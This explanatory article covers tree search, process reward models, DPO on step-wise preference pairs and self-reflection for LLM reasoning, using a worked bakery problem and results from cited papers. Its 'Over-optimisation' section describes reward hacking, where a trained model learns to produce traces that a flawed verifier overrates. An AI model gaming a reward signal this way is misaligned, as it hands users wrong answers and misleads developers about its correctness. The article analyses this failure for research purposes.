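# Tree search and self-reflection for generating reasoning traces, and the over-optimisation of learned verifiers

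## Tree search, verifiers and preference data: the basic parts

Tree search over reasoning traces is a family of methods for improving a language model's step-by-step answers. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and a reasoning trace is the working it writes on the way to an answer. Ordinarily, a model writes one trace from start to finish. In tree search, it proposes several possible next steps, and the system scores them and spends more computation on those that score well. The system can then return the best answer it found, or developers can train the model on the better and worse steps in the hope that it will write better steps without search.

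Tree search depends heavily on the score given to each candidate solution. For some problems, an answer key determines the score. For most, the score comes from a second trained model or from the model's own judgement of its work, and both can be wrong. A search that picks the highest-scoring of many candidates may therefore pick one that was scored too high instead of a good solution. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice, including whether more search helps, whether the scores track correctness, whether scoring errors pass into the trained model, and whether the gains hold on unfamiliar problems.

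### A solution as a tree

As an example, a baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many are left? A good trace for this problem needs two steps: 4 × 6 = 24, then 24 − 9 = 15.

The root of the tree is the problem, and each leaf is a finished solution. Each node in between is a partial solution, made up of the problem and the steps written so far. Each branch is one possible next step. The policy is the language model that proposes these steps, treated as a probability distribution over next steps.

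All the figures for the bakery problem are invented. In this example, a weak policy starts with "4 × 6 = 24" with probability 0.6 and with "4 + 6 = 10" with probability 0.4. After 24, it finishes correctly half the time and otherwise makes a mistake, perhaps by adding the 9. After 10, it always subtracts 9 and answers 1. So 30% of its traces end at 15, 40% end at 1, and the rest end at other wrong numbers. The partial solution ending in 24 is a viable prefix, because the policy can still reach the correct answer from it. The one ending in 10 is a dead end for this policy, though a model that rechecked its work might recover.

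The size of a step is a design choice. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) splits solutions into steps at blank lines. Other systems branch at every token, the word or word fragment that a model generates at one time, and some make each node a whole solution and each branch a rewrite of it. Smaller steps allow more precise feedback but make the tree much bigger.

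### Ways to spend a budget

Suppose there is enough computing time for about eight attempts at the bakery problem.

The simplest plan is repeated sampling, such as writing eight separate traces for the same problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measures the result by coverage, the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, which is 94% for s = 0.3 and n = 8.

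Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that when problems differ in difficulty, putting their average success rate into the formula gives only an upper bound on coverage. Suppose the policy never solves one problem and solves another 60% of the time. The average rate is again 0.3, but eight samples give a coverage of only about half, because the first problem stays unsolved however many samples are drawn.

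Coverage also does not determine which answer to return. Majority vote returns the most common final answer and needs no scorer. It fails on the bakery problem because the policy's most likely answer is 1, and drawing more samples makes that failure more likely. Best-of-N samples N complete solutions and returns the one scored highest by a learned verifier, which is a model trained to estimate correctness. It can therefore return 15 even though 15 is in the minority. If the verifier overrates one of the five or six wrong traces in the batch, best-of-N can return that trace instead.

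Beam search applies the scores earlier. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes a version in which the policy writes N first steps, the verifier keeps the best N/M, and the policy writes M continuations of each survivor, which brings the number back to N. With N = 8 and M = 4, eight openings shrink to two and grow to eight again. The policy writes about as much as it would for eight full traces, but less of that writing goes to openings that look bad. However, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) stress in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* that once the search drops the correct prefix, even perfectly accurate scores at every later step cannot restore it. In the bakery problem, the search would fail this way at the first step if the verifier scored "4 + 6 = 10" highest.

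A partial remedy is lookahead, where the policy writes a few steps ahead before the verifier scores the current one. *LATTS* (2025) describes lookahead as close to a deterministic form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). MCTS goes further by keeping weak branches in the tree, so that the search can return to them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats this ability to backtrack as the main distinction between search methods, since greedy and beam search prune branches permanently.

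Two methods that each draw eight samples can use quite different amounts of compute, so a fair comparison has to count more than samples. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) notes that lookahead samples extra steps at every step of the search, and these have to count towards its compute budget. Scoring uses compute too. By the rough formula in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a verifier as large as the policy that processes as many tokens doubles the total. The paper proposes that researchers report the compute used by the policy, the scorer and any exact checking separately, along with elapsed time.

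### Monte Carlo tree search

Rémi Coulom introduced MCTS for computer Go, and it later became a core part of the Go program AlphaGo (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*). In a game, the search has to model an opponent's replies, but reasoning has no opponent, so the search only looks for a good sequence of steps.

For each branch the search stores a visit count N and a Q value, its running estimate of how well things go after taking that step. It then repeats four phases:

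1. Selection. Starting at the root, the search follows the branch with the best selection score, then does the same at the next node, until it reaches the edge of the explored tree.
2. Expansion. The policy proposes new next steps there, and the search adds them as nodes.
3. Simulation. The policy writes a rollout, a completion of the partial solution through to a final answer, and something scores the result. Some systems skip the rollout and use a trained model's estimate.
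4. Backup. The search carries the score back up the path to the root, raising each visit count by one and updating each Q value.

The selection score has to balance two aims: going back to steps that have done well, and trying steps that have had few chances. A common rule, called PUCT, is

Q(child) + c · p(child) · √N(parent) / (1 + N(child))

where p is the probability that the policy gave the step and c sets the appetite for exploration. The second term is large for a step that the policy finds likely and the search has rarely visited, and it shrinks as the visits pile up. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, use this rule with a length penalty on p, so that the search doesn't drift towards long-winded steps. An older rule, UCT, replaces the second term with c · √(ln N(parent) / N(child)) and makes no use of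 the policy's probabilities.

Now apply PUCT to the bakery problem with c = 1 after six visits to the root. Child A, "4 × 6 = 24", has Q = 0.5, p = 0.6 and 5 visits. Child B, "4 + 6 = 10", has Q = 0.3, p = 0.4 and 1 visit. The square root of 6 is about 2.45, so

- A scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 2.45 / 6, or about 0.745;
- B scores 0.3 + 0.4 × 2.45 / 2, or about 0.79.

The search explores B, although B has the lower Q value. One visit is thin evidence, and the rule pays for a second look.

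The next selection depends on the scorer. Let Q be a plain average of the scores so far. If the new rollout ends at 1 and the scorer gives it 0, B's Q value drops to 0.15. With seven visits at the root, the selection scores are then about 0.50 for B and 0.76 for A, so the search goes back to A. If the scorer is instead a learned verifier that gives the same wrong rollout 0.9, B's Q value rises to 0.6 and its selection score to about 0.95, so the search stays in B even though that branch contains no correct answer. The selection rule can correct for too few visits, but not for a verifier that makes the same mistake at each visit.

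### Where the score comes from

An outcome check is the most reliable source of feedback. It compares the final answer with an answer key, runs a program's tests, or gives a proof to a proof checker. But a faulty program can pass a finite set of tests, and an answer key doesn't check the steps. The larger limitation is that somebody must already have the answer or the tests.

An outcome verifier, also called an outcome reward model, is a model trained to estimate the probability that a finished solution is right. It learns from solutions labelled right or wrong, and can then score new solutions to problems that have no answer key.

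A value model estimates the chance that the policy will finish correctly from a given partial solution. For the weak policy above, the true value is 0.5 for the prefix ending in 24 and zero for the one ending in 10. These values depend on the policy. A stronger model would almost always finish correctly from the prefix ending in 24, so its value would be nearly 1.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step for correctness. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a function that takes the problem and the steps so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for the latest step. The training data usually mark the position of the first wrong step in each solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that the labels stop there because, after the first error, it becomes unclear what it would mean for a later step to be correct. Ranking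 whole solutions with a PRM requires combining the step scores into a single number. Zhang and colleagues multiply them, so steps scored 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Other systems take the lowest score or the last one. The choice matters because a product of numbers below one shrinks as a solution gets longer.

The policy can also score its own solutions. This is called self-evaluation, and it is one part of self-reflection, which also includes criticising and revising one's own steps. Xie and colleagues ask the model whether a partial solution is correct and use the probability it gives to the option meaning "correct" as a score. They then add an outcome term, which is +1 for a finished solution with the right answer, −1 for a finished solution with a wrong answer, and 0 for an unfinished solution, which has no answer to check yet. If the model rates a solution at 0.8, the total is therefore −0.2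 if the solution is finished and its answer is wrong, and 0.8 if it is unfinished.

### A correct step and a promising step

A PRM in the strict sense estimates whether a step is correct, while a value model estimates whether the step leads to a correct answer. The two get mixed up largely because of how developers make training labels. Paying people to check every step is expensive, so developers often run several rollouts from a step (Zhang and colleagues ran eight) and count how many reach the right answer. A soft label is the fraction of rollouts that succeed. A hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 if none do.

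Two rarer first steps in the bakery problem can lead to wrong answers. One is "4 × 6 = 26", an arithmetic error that the model sometimes corrects later. The other is "9 rolls are one and a half trays", which is true but leads to fractions, where a weak policy tends to make mistakes.

| First step | Correct? | Rollouts reaching 15, out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24 | yes | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
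| 9 rolls are one and a half trays | yes | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 4 × 6 = 26 | no | 3 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 4 + 6 = 10 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hard label marks the false step 4 × 6 = 26 as correct, and the soft label scores it higher than a true statement. The hard label would also have marked the correct fractions step as wrong if its one successful rollout had failed. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes both errors: a wrong step earns a high reward because the policy later corrects itself, and a correct step earns a low one because the policy later fails.

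The better quantity to estimate depends on the task. The chance of finishing correctly is arguably more useful for steering a search towards an answer, while step correctness is more useful for teaching a model to reason soundly or vouching for a solution that somebody will rely on. The literature uses "process reward model" (PRM) for models of either quantity. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists correctness-based and value-based versions side by side, so readers need to check how a particular PRM's developers made the labels. Here the term means a model of step correctness unless the text notes otherwise.

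### Preference pairs and direct preference optimisation

A finished search tree contains many step-wise preference pairs. Each pair consists of two alternative next steps from the same partial solution, with one marked as better. At the root of the bakery tree, "4 × 6 = 24" might be preferred to "4 + 6 = 10". One level down, after 24, "24 − 9 = 15" might be preferred to "24 + 9 = 33". Xie and colleagues take the steps with the highest and lowest Q values at each depth, so a tree of depth T gives T pairs.

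Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it for human preferences between whole responses. The earlier procedure first trained a reward model on the preferences and then used reinforcement learning to maximise that model's score; DPO adjusts the policy directly. Write x for the problem plus the steps so far, y⁺ for the preferred step and y⁻ for the rejected one. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

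L = −log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

Here π is the policy being trained, π_ref is a frozen reference copy, usually of the initial policy, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The method measures how much more likely the preferred step is under π than under π_ref, subtracts the same measure for the rejected step, and trains the policy to increase the difference. The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the policy close to the reference.

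Suppose β = 1. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the difference is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training moves "4 × 6 = 24" from probability 0.6 to 0.8 and "4 + 6 = 10" from 0.4 to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.32. Rafailov and colleagues show that the update gives a pair more weight the more strongly the current policy misorders it.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two steps, so it can fall while both become less likely, provided that the rejected step's probability falls faster. A pair also omits the size of the difference in Q, so a narrow and doubtful win counts as much as a clear one. Xie and colleagues reduce this problem by using visit counts. If the preferred step had 6 visits and the rejected one 2, their formula gives a weight of 0.25 to the possibility that the label is reversed. This helps with noise from too few visits, but not with consistent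 scoring errors. If the scorer had consistently overrated "4 + 6 = 10", the wrong step would have received most of the visits, the formula would have treated the label as probably correct, and DPO would have raised that step's probability.

### Over-optimisation

A learned score equals the true quality of a solution plus some error, and the search can use only the sum. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate therefore favours solutions with large positive errors as much as it favours good solutions. This may hardly matter with two or three candidates, but with thousands there is a fair chance that some wrong trace outscores every right one. Over-optimisation means pushing a learned score so hard that it keeps rising while true correctness stalls or falls, often after both have risen together at first. This can happen even when the verifier is good on average, because it can be accurate on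 the traces that the policy usually writes and badly wrong on unusual ones that only a long search finds. When a trained model has learned to produce such traces by itself, researchers call this reward hacking.

### Searching at answer time and searching for training data

Wei and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, distinguish two uses of the same search by what happens to the score afterwards. At answer time, the score guides work on one problem and is then discarded, leaving the model unchanged. If the search is used to make training data, training incorporates the score into the model's weights. The second use follows AlphaZero, a game-playing program that trained on the results of its own search.

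Searching at answer time and searching to make training data carry different risks. A user's question seldom comes with an answer key, so a search at answer time usually has to rely on a learned verifier or the model's own judgement, and the search has to be run again for every question. But a bad score spoils only one answer, and the operator can quickly replace the verifier or shorten the search. Developers who make training data run the search once, and they can choose problems with known answers, so an outcome check can catch many of the verifier's mistakes. The mistakes that get through are harder to undo, because training on a wrongly ranked pair changes the policy's behaviour even on problems that weren't part of the search. If developers repeat the cycle, the altered policy proposes the steps for the next round of search, and it also scores them if the method has the policy evaluate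 its own steps.

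## The case for tree search as a source of step-by-step training data

Supporters of tree search value it because final answers to maths and science problems are easy to collect, while labels for individual steps are expensive. Checking a trace's final answer can show that the trace failed, but not which step went wrong. Tree search can roughly locate the error by comparing how often continuations from neighbouring steps reach the right answer, which turns the right-or-wrong checks at the leaves into a label for every step in the tree.

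Training on those labels should improve the policy, and a better policy should then search better, as in the AlphaZero cycle. Xie and colleagues describe MCTS in AlphaZero as a policy improvement operator. The search improves on the policy's first choices, and the policy then learns to make the better choices without searching. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber described a similar loop in 2017 under the name expert iteration. A fast network (the apprentice) learns to imitate a slow search (the expert), and the improved network then guides the next round of search.

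A chemistry question about burning methane illustrates the improvement. At the last step, Xie and colleagues' policy gave two candidates nearly equal probabilities, 0.380 for the first and 0.388 for the second. The search gave the first a Q value of 0.71 and the second −0.45. Training on that pair teaches the policy to favour the first.

Chen, Liao and colleagues point out in *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024) that a finished solution, unlike a finished game of Go, has to be checked against a known answer to tell whether it succeeded. Their method, like every other method in this section, therefore needs problems with known answers to make training data.

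Preference training on whole answers also learns from both right and wrong traces, so the case for tree search depends on step labels adding information that whole-answer preferences lack. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that a preference between whole solutions doesn't show which step of the rejected one caused the mistake. Suppose a rejected solution to the bakery problem begins "6 × 4 = 24" and then adds 9 instead of subtracting it. DPO on whole answers lowers the probability of the whole rejected solution, including its correct first step. A step-wise pair shares that first step and differs only in what follows, so it affects only the choice between adding and subtracting.

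### How one method labels its steps

Xie and colleagues built the most direct version of this idea, with a search that produces step-wise pairs and DPO that trains on them. Each partial or finished solution gets the score described earlier, here called R: the model's own rating plus the outcome term. The reward for a step is the change in R that the step produces. The backup phase then computes

Q(step) = reward(step) + γ · V(next partial solution)

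where V is the average Q value of the steps that follow, weighted by their visits, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

For example, with γ = 1, the model might rate the bakery problem alone at 0.5, the prefix ending in 24 at 0.7 and the prefix ending in 10 at 0.6.

- After 24, the search tries the right ending three times and the wrong ending, 24 + 9 = 33, once. The model rates these finished solutions at 0.8 and 0.4, so their scores are 1.8 and −0.6. The last steps have Q values of 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1 and −0.6 − 0.7 = −1.3, and V is (3 × 1.1 − 1.3) / 4 = 0.5. The opening "4 × 6 = 24" has a reward of 0.2, which makes its Q value 0.7.
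- After 10, the search only ever reaches the wrong answer 1. The model rates that solution at 0.5, so it scores −0.5, and the last step has a Q value of −1.1. The opening "4 + 6 = 10" has a reward of 0.1 and a Q value of −1.0.

The model rated both openings about equally, but the search assigns them different values. The model's rating of each opening cancels out because the backup adds it on the way into the prefix and subtracts it on the way out. With γ = 1, a step's Q value is the average score of the finished solutions below it, minus the score of the starting point. A right solution always scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so the answer key largely determines the scores, and self-evaluation mainly separates solutions with the same outcome.

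The experiments fit this reading. Before any preference training, search with both signals solved 83.0% of ARC-Challenge (hard school science questions) and 85.8% of GSM8K (grade-school word problems). Without self-evaluation, it solved 82.5% and 84.4%. Search therefore depended little on the self-evaluations in these tests, and they were unreliable unless the prompt included the reference answer.

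Each depth of the tree supplies one training pair, the highest-Q and lowest-Q children of a single parent. The method picks the parent with the largest product of its visit count and the range of its children's visit counts. A parent with 12 visits, split 9 and 3 between two children, scores 12 × 6 = 72, while one with 14 visits, split 8 and 6, scores 14 × 2 = 28. The rule favours parents that the search visited often and from which it visited one child much more than another.

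The visit counts also set how far the loss allows for a reversed label. With N_w visits to the preferred step and N_l to the rejected one, the weight on the reversed label is

α = 1 / (N_w/N_l + 1)

With 9 visits against 3, α is 1 / (9/3 + 1) = 0.25, so the pair contributes 0.75 times the ordinary DPO loss plus 0.25 times the loss with the two steps swapped. This smoothed loss is lowest when β times the gap between the steps equals the logarithm of the visit ratio, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

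This restraint is weaker than it looks. Xie and colleagues set β to 0.1, so for a visit ratio of 3 the best gap is about 11. At that gap, the odds of the preferred step over the rejected one are 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) times those under the reference model. Also, when the step with the higher Q value has fewer visits, α exceeds one half and the loss pushes the policy towards the step labelled as worse.

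### Why the data should come from the current policy

After each round of training, the updated policy builds the next batch of trees. Xie and colleagues justify this choice with a theorem about a simplified setting, in which a prompt has one best response and n worse ones. In each round, a sampler draws two different responses, a judge labels them, and training continues until the DPO loss is exactly zero.

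The proof relies on the fact that this loss reaches zero as soon as the rejected response has zero probability, whether or not the preferred response has become more likely. Training therefore removes the bad responses in the training data but need not change the others.

Now suppose the sampler is fixed, perhaps because the pairs come from another model. Suppose also that some bad response has a probability of at least c under the current policy, but the sampler draws it with probability at most ε. Over M rounds of two draws each, the chance that it never appears is at least 1 − 2εM. In that case, some policy fits all the training data perfectly and still gives the best response a probability of at most 1 − c. With ε = 0.01, M = 10 and c = 0.4, this failure is possible at least 80% of the time. For example, a strong model that almost never writes "4 + 6 = 10" would be a poor source of pairs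 for a student that writes it in 40% of its attempts.

When the samples come from the current policy, a rejected response's probability drops to zero and it can't be drawn again. Each round eliminates at least one more bad response, so after slightly more than n rounds only the best response is left.

The theorem is a good argument for fresh data, but it isn't specific to trees, since it applies equally to pairs of whole answers. It also assumes that the best response wins every comparison. If a scoring error made that response lose once, the same reasoning would remove it permanently. Real training also never drives the loss to zero. Xie and colleagues think this is why accuracy in their experiments rose and then dipped: a mediocre response can lose to a good one in one round, keep a low probability, and then become more likely in a later round by beating a worse one.

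### What the tree added

The experiments used Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 540,000 maths and coding problems. For the maths runs, the team built trees for problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each problem took about two minutes to search, so one pass through all 24,000 would have taken about 30 days on a single A100 graphics processor. The team usually stopped after 30% of the data because accuracy had levelled off.

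The main results in 2024 were a rise from 75.9% to 81.8% on GSM8K, from 28.9% to 34.7% on MATH, and from 60.6% to 76.4% on ARC-Challenge. These scores are now only of historical interest, but the comparison between training methods still matters. The GSM8K and MATH results come from a version that included the dataset's own written solutions in the search. The table shows the results without those solutions, along with results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions.

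| Training (accuracy, %) | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.9 | 28.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers, no reasoning | – | – | 73.9 | 79.3 |
| Whole-answer preferences | 79.7 | 32.9 | 75.3 | 63.1 |
| Tree pairs from the starting model only | 79.9 | 31.9 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| Tree pairs from the current policy | 80.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
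| The same, with written solutions in the search | 81.8 | 34.7 | – | – |

Tree search adds little in maths. The whole-answer method also used the answer key and self-evaluation, with a similar compute budget, and scored one point lower than tree search on GSM8K and 0.7 points higher on MATH. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so one point is about 13 problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Better labels seem to have mattered more than the tree. Adding the written solutions raised the accuracy of the training signal from 81.2% to 97.9% and MATH accuracy by 2.5 points.

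The gain on ARC-Challenge was large, but the starting model had been fine-tuned on maths and code, so almost any training on science questions was likely to help. Fine-tuning on the answers alone reached 73.9%. The tree method scored 2.5 points higher, though it used less than half of the training data. On CommonsenseQA, fine-tuning on the answers did better than the tree method.

The best result for step-level pairs themselves is nevertheless on CommonsenseQA, where they beat whole-answer preferences by almost 12 points. Xie and colleagues also report a gain on a science dataset that they kept out of training. The gains from sampling fresh data from the current policy follow a similar pattern to those from step-level pairs. They were less than a point in maths, where the starting model was already well trained, and about six points on each of the other two benchmarks.

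### Other ways to get step labels from an answer key

Four other systems also derive step labels from answers: the two from Chen, Liao and colleagues, *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) and *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They differ in how they compute the labels and how they use them.

The two systems from Chen, Liao and colleagues both score a right final answer at +1 and a wrong one at −1, and average these scores up the tree. For unfinished solutions, AlphaMath uses a value model, a single extra layer on top of the language model, to estimate how the solution will turn out, while the preference version assigns a zero. In both systems, the Q value reflects how often a step leads to a right answer but does not measure the quality of the reasoning.

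ReST-MCTS also tries to measure progress. It treats a step as correct if any branch below it in the tree reaches the known answer, and gives more credit when fewer steps remain. A correct step adds (1 − v) / (m + 1), where v is the value before the step and m is the number of steps still needed after it. An incorrect step subtracts the same amount, with a floor at zero. In the bakery problem, "4 × 6 = 24" leaves one step to go and moves the value from 0 to 0.5. Then "24 − 9 = 15" moves it to 1. If the second step is instead the incorrect "24 + 9 = 33", it makes no progress, so m stays at 1 and the value falls to 0.25. The rule has the same weakness as hard labels, because it counts a false step as correct if the policy happens to recover from it.

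rStar-Math adds a second check. The policy writes Python code alongside each step, and the search discards any step whose code fails to run. This catches some bad steps, but not those with a wrong plan, since the code for "4 + 6 = 10" runs perfectly well. For the rest, the search adds +1 or −1 to every step on a path according to its final answer. From the third round on, a learned verifier supplies the first estimate for each new step, but the answer key still scores every finished solution during data generation.

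Guan and colleagues acknowledge that even with many rollouts, these Q values are too noisy to serve as exact scores. For example, too little exploration can overrate a weak step. So for each step they use only the two candidates with the highest Q values, which must lead to right answers, and the two with the lowest, which must lead to wrong ones. They train the verifier to rank the first pair above the second, so it doesn't have to learn exact scores.

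The table also shows that three of the four policies learn by imitating complete, correct traces and never train on step labels. The step labels instead train a value model or verifier, which improves the next search.

| System | What the policy trains on | Model | MATH accuracy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMath (Chen and colleagues) | Correct traces | DeepSeekMath-Base-7B | 33.2 → 53.6 |
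| Step-level value preference optimisation (Chen and colleagues) | Step-wise pairs | DeepSeekMath-Base-7B after fine-tuning | 56.9 → 59.5 |
| ReST-MCTS (Zhang and colleagues) | Correct traces | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 20.8 → 34.3 |
| rStar-Math (Guan and colleagues) | Correct traces | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8 → 90.0, with search at answer time |

These gains aren't comparable, and the largest ones are the weakest evidence about the training data. rStar-Math scored 90.0% by searching over 64 solution paths for each test problem, with the verifier guiding the search. With eight paths it already reached 89.4%. The result is impressive for a model of that size, but it reflects the combined effect of a better policy, a trained verifier and a lot of extra computation at answer time.

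AlphaMath's 20-point gain doesn't have that problem, because the trained policy writes a single trace. AlphaMath also needed no written solutions, only 15,000 questions with their answers. But it started from a raw pretrained model that saw two examples in its prompt, and such a model can improve a lot with any relevant training. When Chen and colleagues applied the method to a version of the same model already trained on 27,000 worked solutions, MATH accuracy rose from 56.1% to 58.8%. Using the value model to guide a beam search made a bigger difference, raising the trained policy's score from 53.6% to 66.3%, in 2.3 seconds per problem. A majority vote over five samples reached 61.8% in 2.9 seconds.

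The preference version gives the cleanest test of step labels in maths. Fine-tuning on correct solutions scored 56.9% on MATH, DPO on whole solutions scored 57.1%, and the full step-level method scored 59.5%. On GSM8K the figures were 77.7%, 78.9% and 81.7%. Part of the step-level method's lead comes from an extra loss term that ties the policy's preferences to the value model's estimates. Without that term, it scored 58.3% on MATH and 80.2% on GSM8K, which is 1.2 and 1.3 points above whole-solution DPO. This gain is small, but more favourable to trees than what Xie and colleagues found on MATH.

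ReST-MCTS compares its tree-based method with a simpler one, ReST-EM, which samples ordinary traces and trains on those with right answers. After two rounds on LLaMA-3, the tree-based method scored 34.3% on MATH and the simpler one 33.5%. The untrained model scored 20.8%, but a few worked examples in its prompt raised that to 30.0%, so both gains are smaller than they look. MATH accuracy fell for the other two models, from 29.3% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 25.2% to 23.9% for SciGLM, a science model.

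Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe continuous improvement in all three. The average score over MATH and two other benchmarks did improve continuously, rising by two to five points, but the score on MATH, which is closest to the problems they trained on, did not. The results for their value model were better. After self-training, search with it reached 48.5% on MATH, compared with 42.5% for majority voting with the same number of tokens.

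### Tree search inside reinforcement learning

By 2025 many developers had moved from preference pairs to reinforcement learning with checkable answers. A common method that needs no tree, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of complete answers to a problem, checks each against the answer key, and makes the above-average ones more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Supporters of search replied that independent samples explore poorly and that a tree could assign credit more precisely. *DeepSearch* (2025) makes this case and builds MCTS into the training loop, arguing that most earlier methods had used search only when answering problems.

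The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (June 2026) still called this a largely open research area. It describes three systems that start new branches at the tokens where the model is most uncertain, instead of resampling whole answers. TreeRL gets its step-level feedback from the tree, so it needs no separate PRM. TreePO reuses computation shared by branches, which reduces the computation needed to generate text by up to 43%. BFS-PO starts from the shortest correct solution found so far, to train the model to be concise.

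A search tree can give each step of a solution its own credit. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) follows DeepSearch in giving each step a value from the tree, then subtracts the average reward of all the finished solutions. Suppose a tree for the bakery problem has eight finished solutions, each worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Four start with "4 × 6 = 24", and three of those are right. The other four start with "4 + 6 = 10" and are all wrong. The average reward is 0.375, so the first opening gets a credit of 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375 and the second gets 0 − 0.375 = −0.375.

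Without its rescaling of rewards, GRPO would give the correct opening a credit of 0.625 in each of the three successful traces and −0.375 in the failed one. The average is again 0.375. In this example, the tree removes some of the noise without changing the expected credit, and a developer can also reduce noise by drawing more samples. This may partly explain why the gains have been small. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that tree-based training can yield only modest gains over GRPO-style methods. They cite a report that TreePO performs about as well as GRPO, and the DeepSeek-R1 team's difficulties with MCTS.

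### Counting near-identical steps

Zhang and colleagues blame the visit counts in the UCT rule, which gives a bonus to branches with few visits on the assumption that they are unexplored. Different moves in a board game really are different, but in text the policy can write the same idea in many ways, and each wording gets its own count. In one of their trees, a branch with eight visits solves a problem by substitution. Two other branches have one visit each. One follows the same derivation in other words and the other takes a different approach, but UCT treats them as equally new.

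Their remedy, LPC-MCTS, replaces the counter with a learned estimate of familiarity. A small network takes as input the policy's internal representation of the text, which is the vector of numbers that the policy computes at each token. Each time the search reaches a representation, it draws a new random list of +1s and −1s, and the network learns to predict the list. Since the lists are random, the best prediction is the average of those drawn so far for that representation. The mean square of this average is 1 after one visit, but the signs partly cancel as visits accumulate, so it falls to about 1/n after n visits. Its inverse therefore estimates the count. Similar representations lead to similar predictions, so exploring one wording also raises the estimated count for others with similar representations.

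The paper proves that, in a simplified problem where every inferior strategy comes in m equivalent wordings, a search with separate counters loses m times as much reward in the long run as one with shared counters. The proof assumes that the search identifies equivalent steps without error and that equivalent steps earn the same reward on average. Neither is guaranteed for reasoning. For example, "4 × 6 = 24" and "4 × 6 = 26" look almost the same, and a search that pooled their counts could explore the right one too little after trying the wrong one.

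In practice, the learned counts share evidence only weakly. Sixteen training updates on one branch raised the counts of other branches with the same reasoning pattern by 5.5%, while the counts of branches with a different pattern fell by 3.2%. These changes are in the right direction but far from the full sharing in the theorem.

The main experiments trained two small models to solve maths problems with a code tool, then tested them on five recent contests. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, was the baseline without tree search. No answer key was available at test time, so the search scored each finished solution +1 if it agreed with the current majority answer and −1 otherwise. The table gives average accuracy over the five contests.

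| Training method | Answer-time method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | No search | 21.63 | 51.96 |
| Ordinary MCTS | No search | 22.33 | 53.29 |
| Learned counts | No search | 24.25 | 54.00 |
| DAPO | Ordinary MCTS | 27.54 | 59.67 |
| Ordinary MCTS | Ordinary MCTS | 27.83 | 62.13 |
| Learned counts | Ordinary MCTS | 29.00 | 63.79 |
| Learned counts | Learned counts | 32.79 | 66.50 |

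Using learned counts throughout beat ordinary MCTS by 4.96 points on the first model and 4.37 on the second. The gains were about two points on seven question-answering benchmarks where the models had to look up documents. Zhang and colleagues suggest these gains were smaller because the trees offered fewer choices, with an effective 1.8 branches at the first level compared with about 4 in maths.

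Most of the headline improvement comes from searching at answer time. Without that search, ordinary tree training beat DAPO by only 0.70 and 1.33 points on the two models, and learned counts increased the lead to 2.62 and 2.04. The best method without a tree on each model came within 0.33 and 0.17 points of the learned-count policy. Both of these methods add an incentive to explore during training. The one on Qwen3-4B rewarded unfamiliar reasoning with the same kind of random-list network, so most of the training gain there may come from encouraging exploration, with or without a tree.

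## The case for letting the model reflect on its own steps

Tree search with an answer key can't help with a legal opinion or a reply to a worried patient, because neither has a single right answer. Experts could judge the steps instead, but *Towards Stepwise Domain Knowledge-Driven Reasoning Optimization and Reflection Improvement* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the cost of writing good reasoning by hand for legal exam questions as prohibitive. It is cheaper to ask the model that wrote the steps to judge them.

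Self-reflection only works if judging a step is easier than writing one, which is probably often true. A model has to choose among many continuations when it writes a step, but it examines only one when it judges, and it can use checks that weren't available earlier. Given the answer 15 to the bakery problem, it can add back the 9 rolls sold and see whether the total fills four trays of six. A model that opens with "4 + 6 = 10" in 40% of its attempts might still reject that step most of the time when asked about it directly. Search could then turn the difference between what the model writes and what it accepts into training data, but not where the model repeats its mistake when judging.

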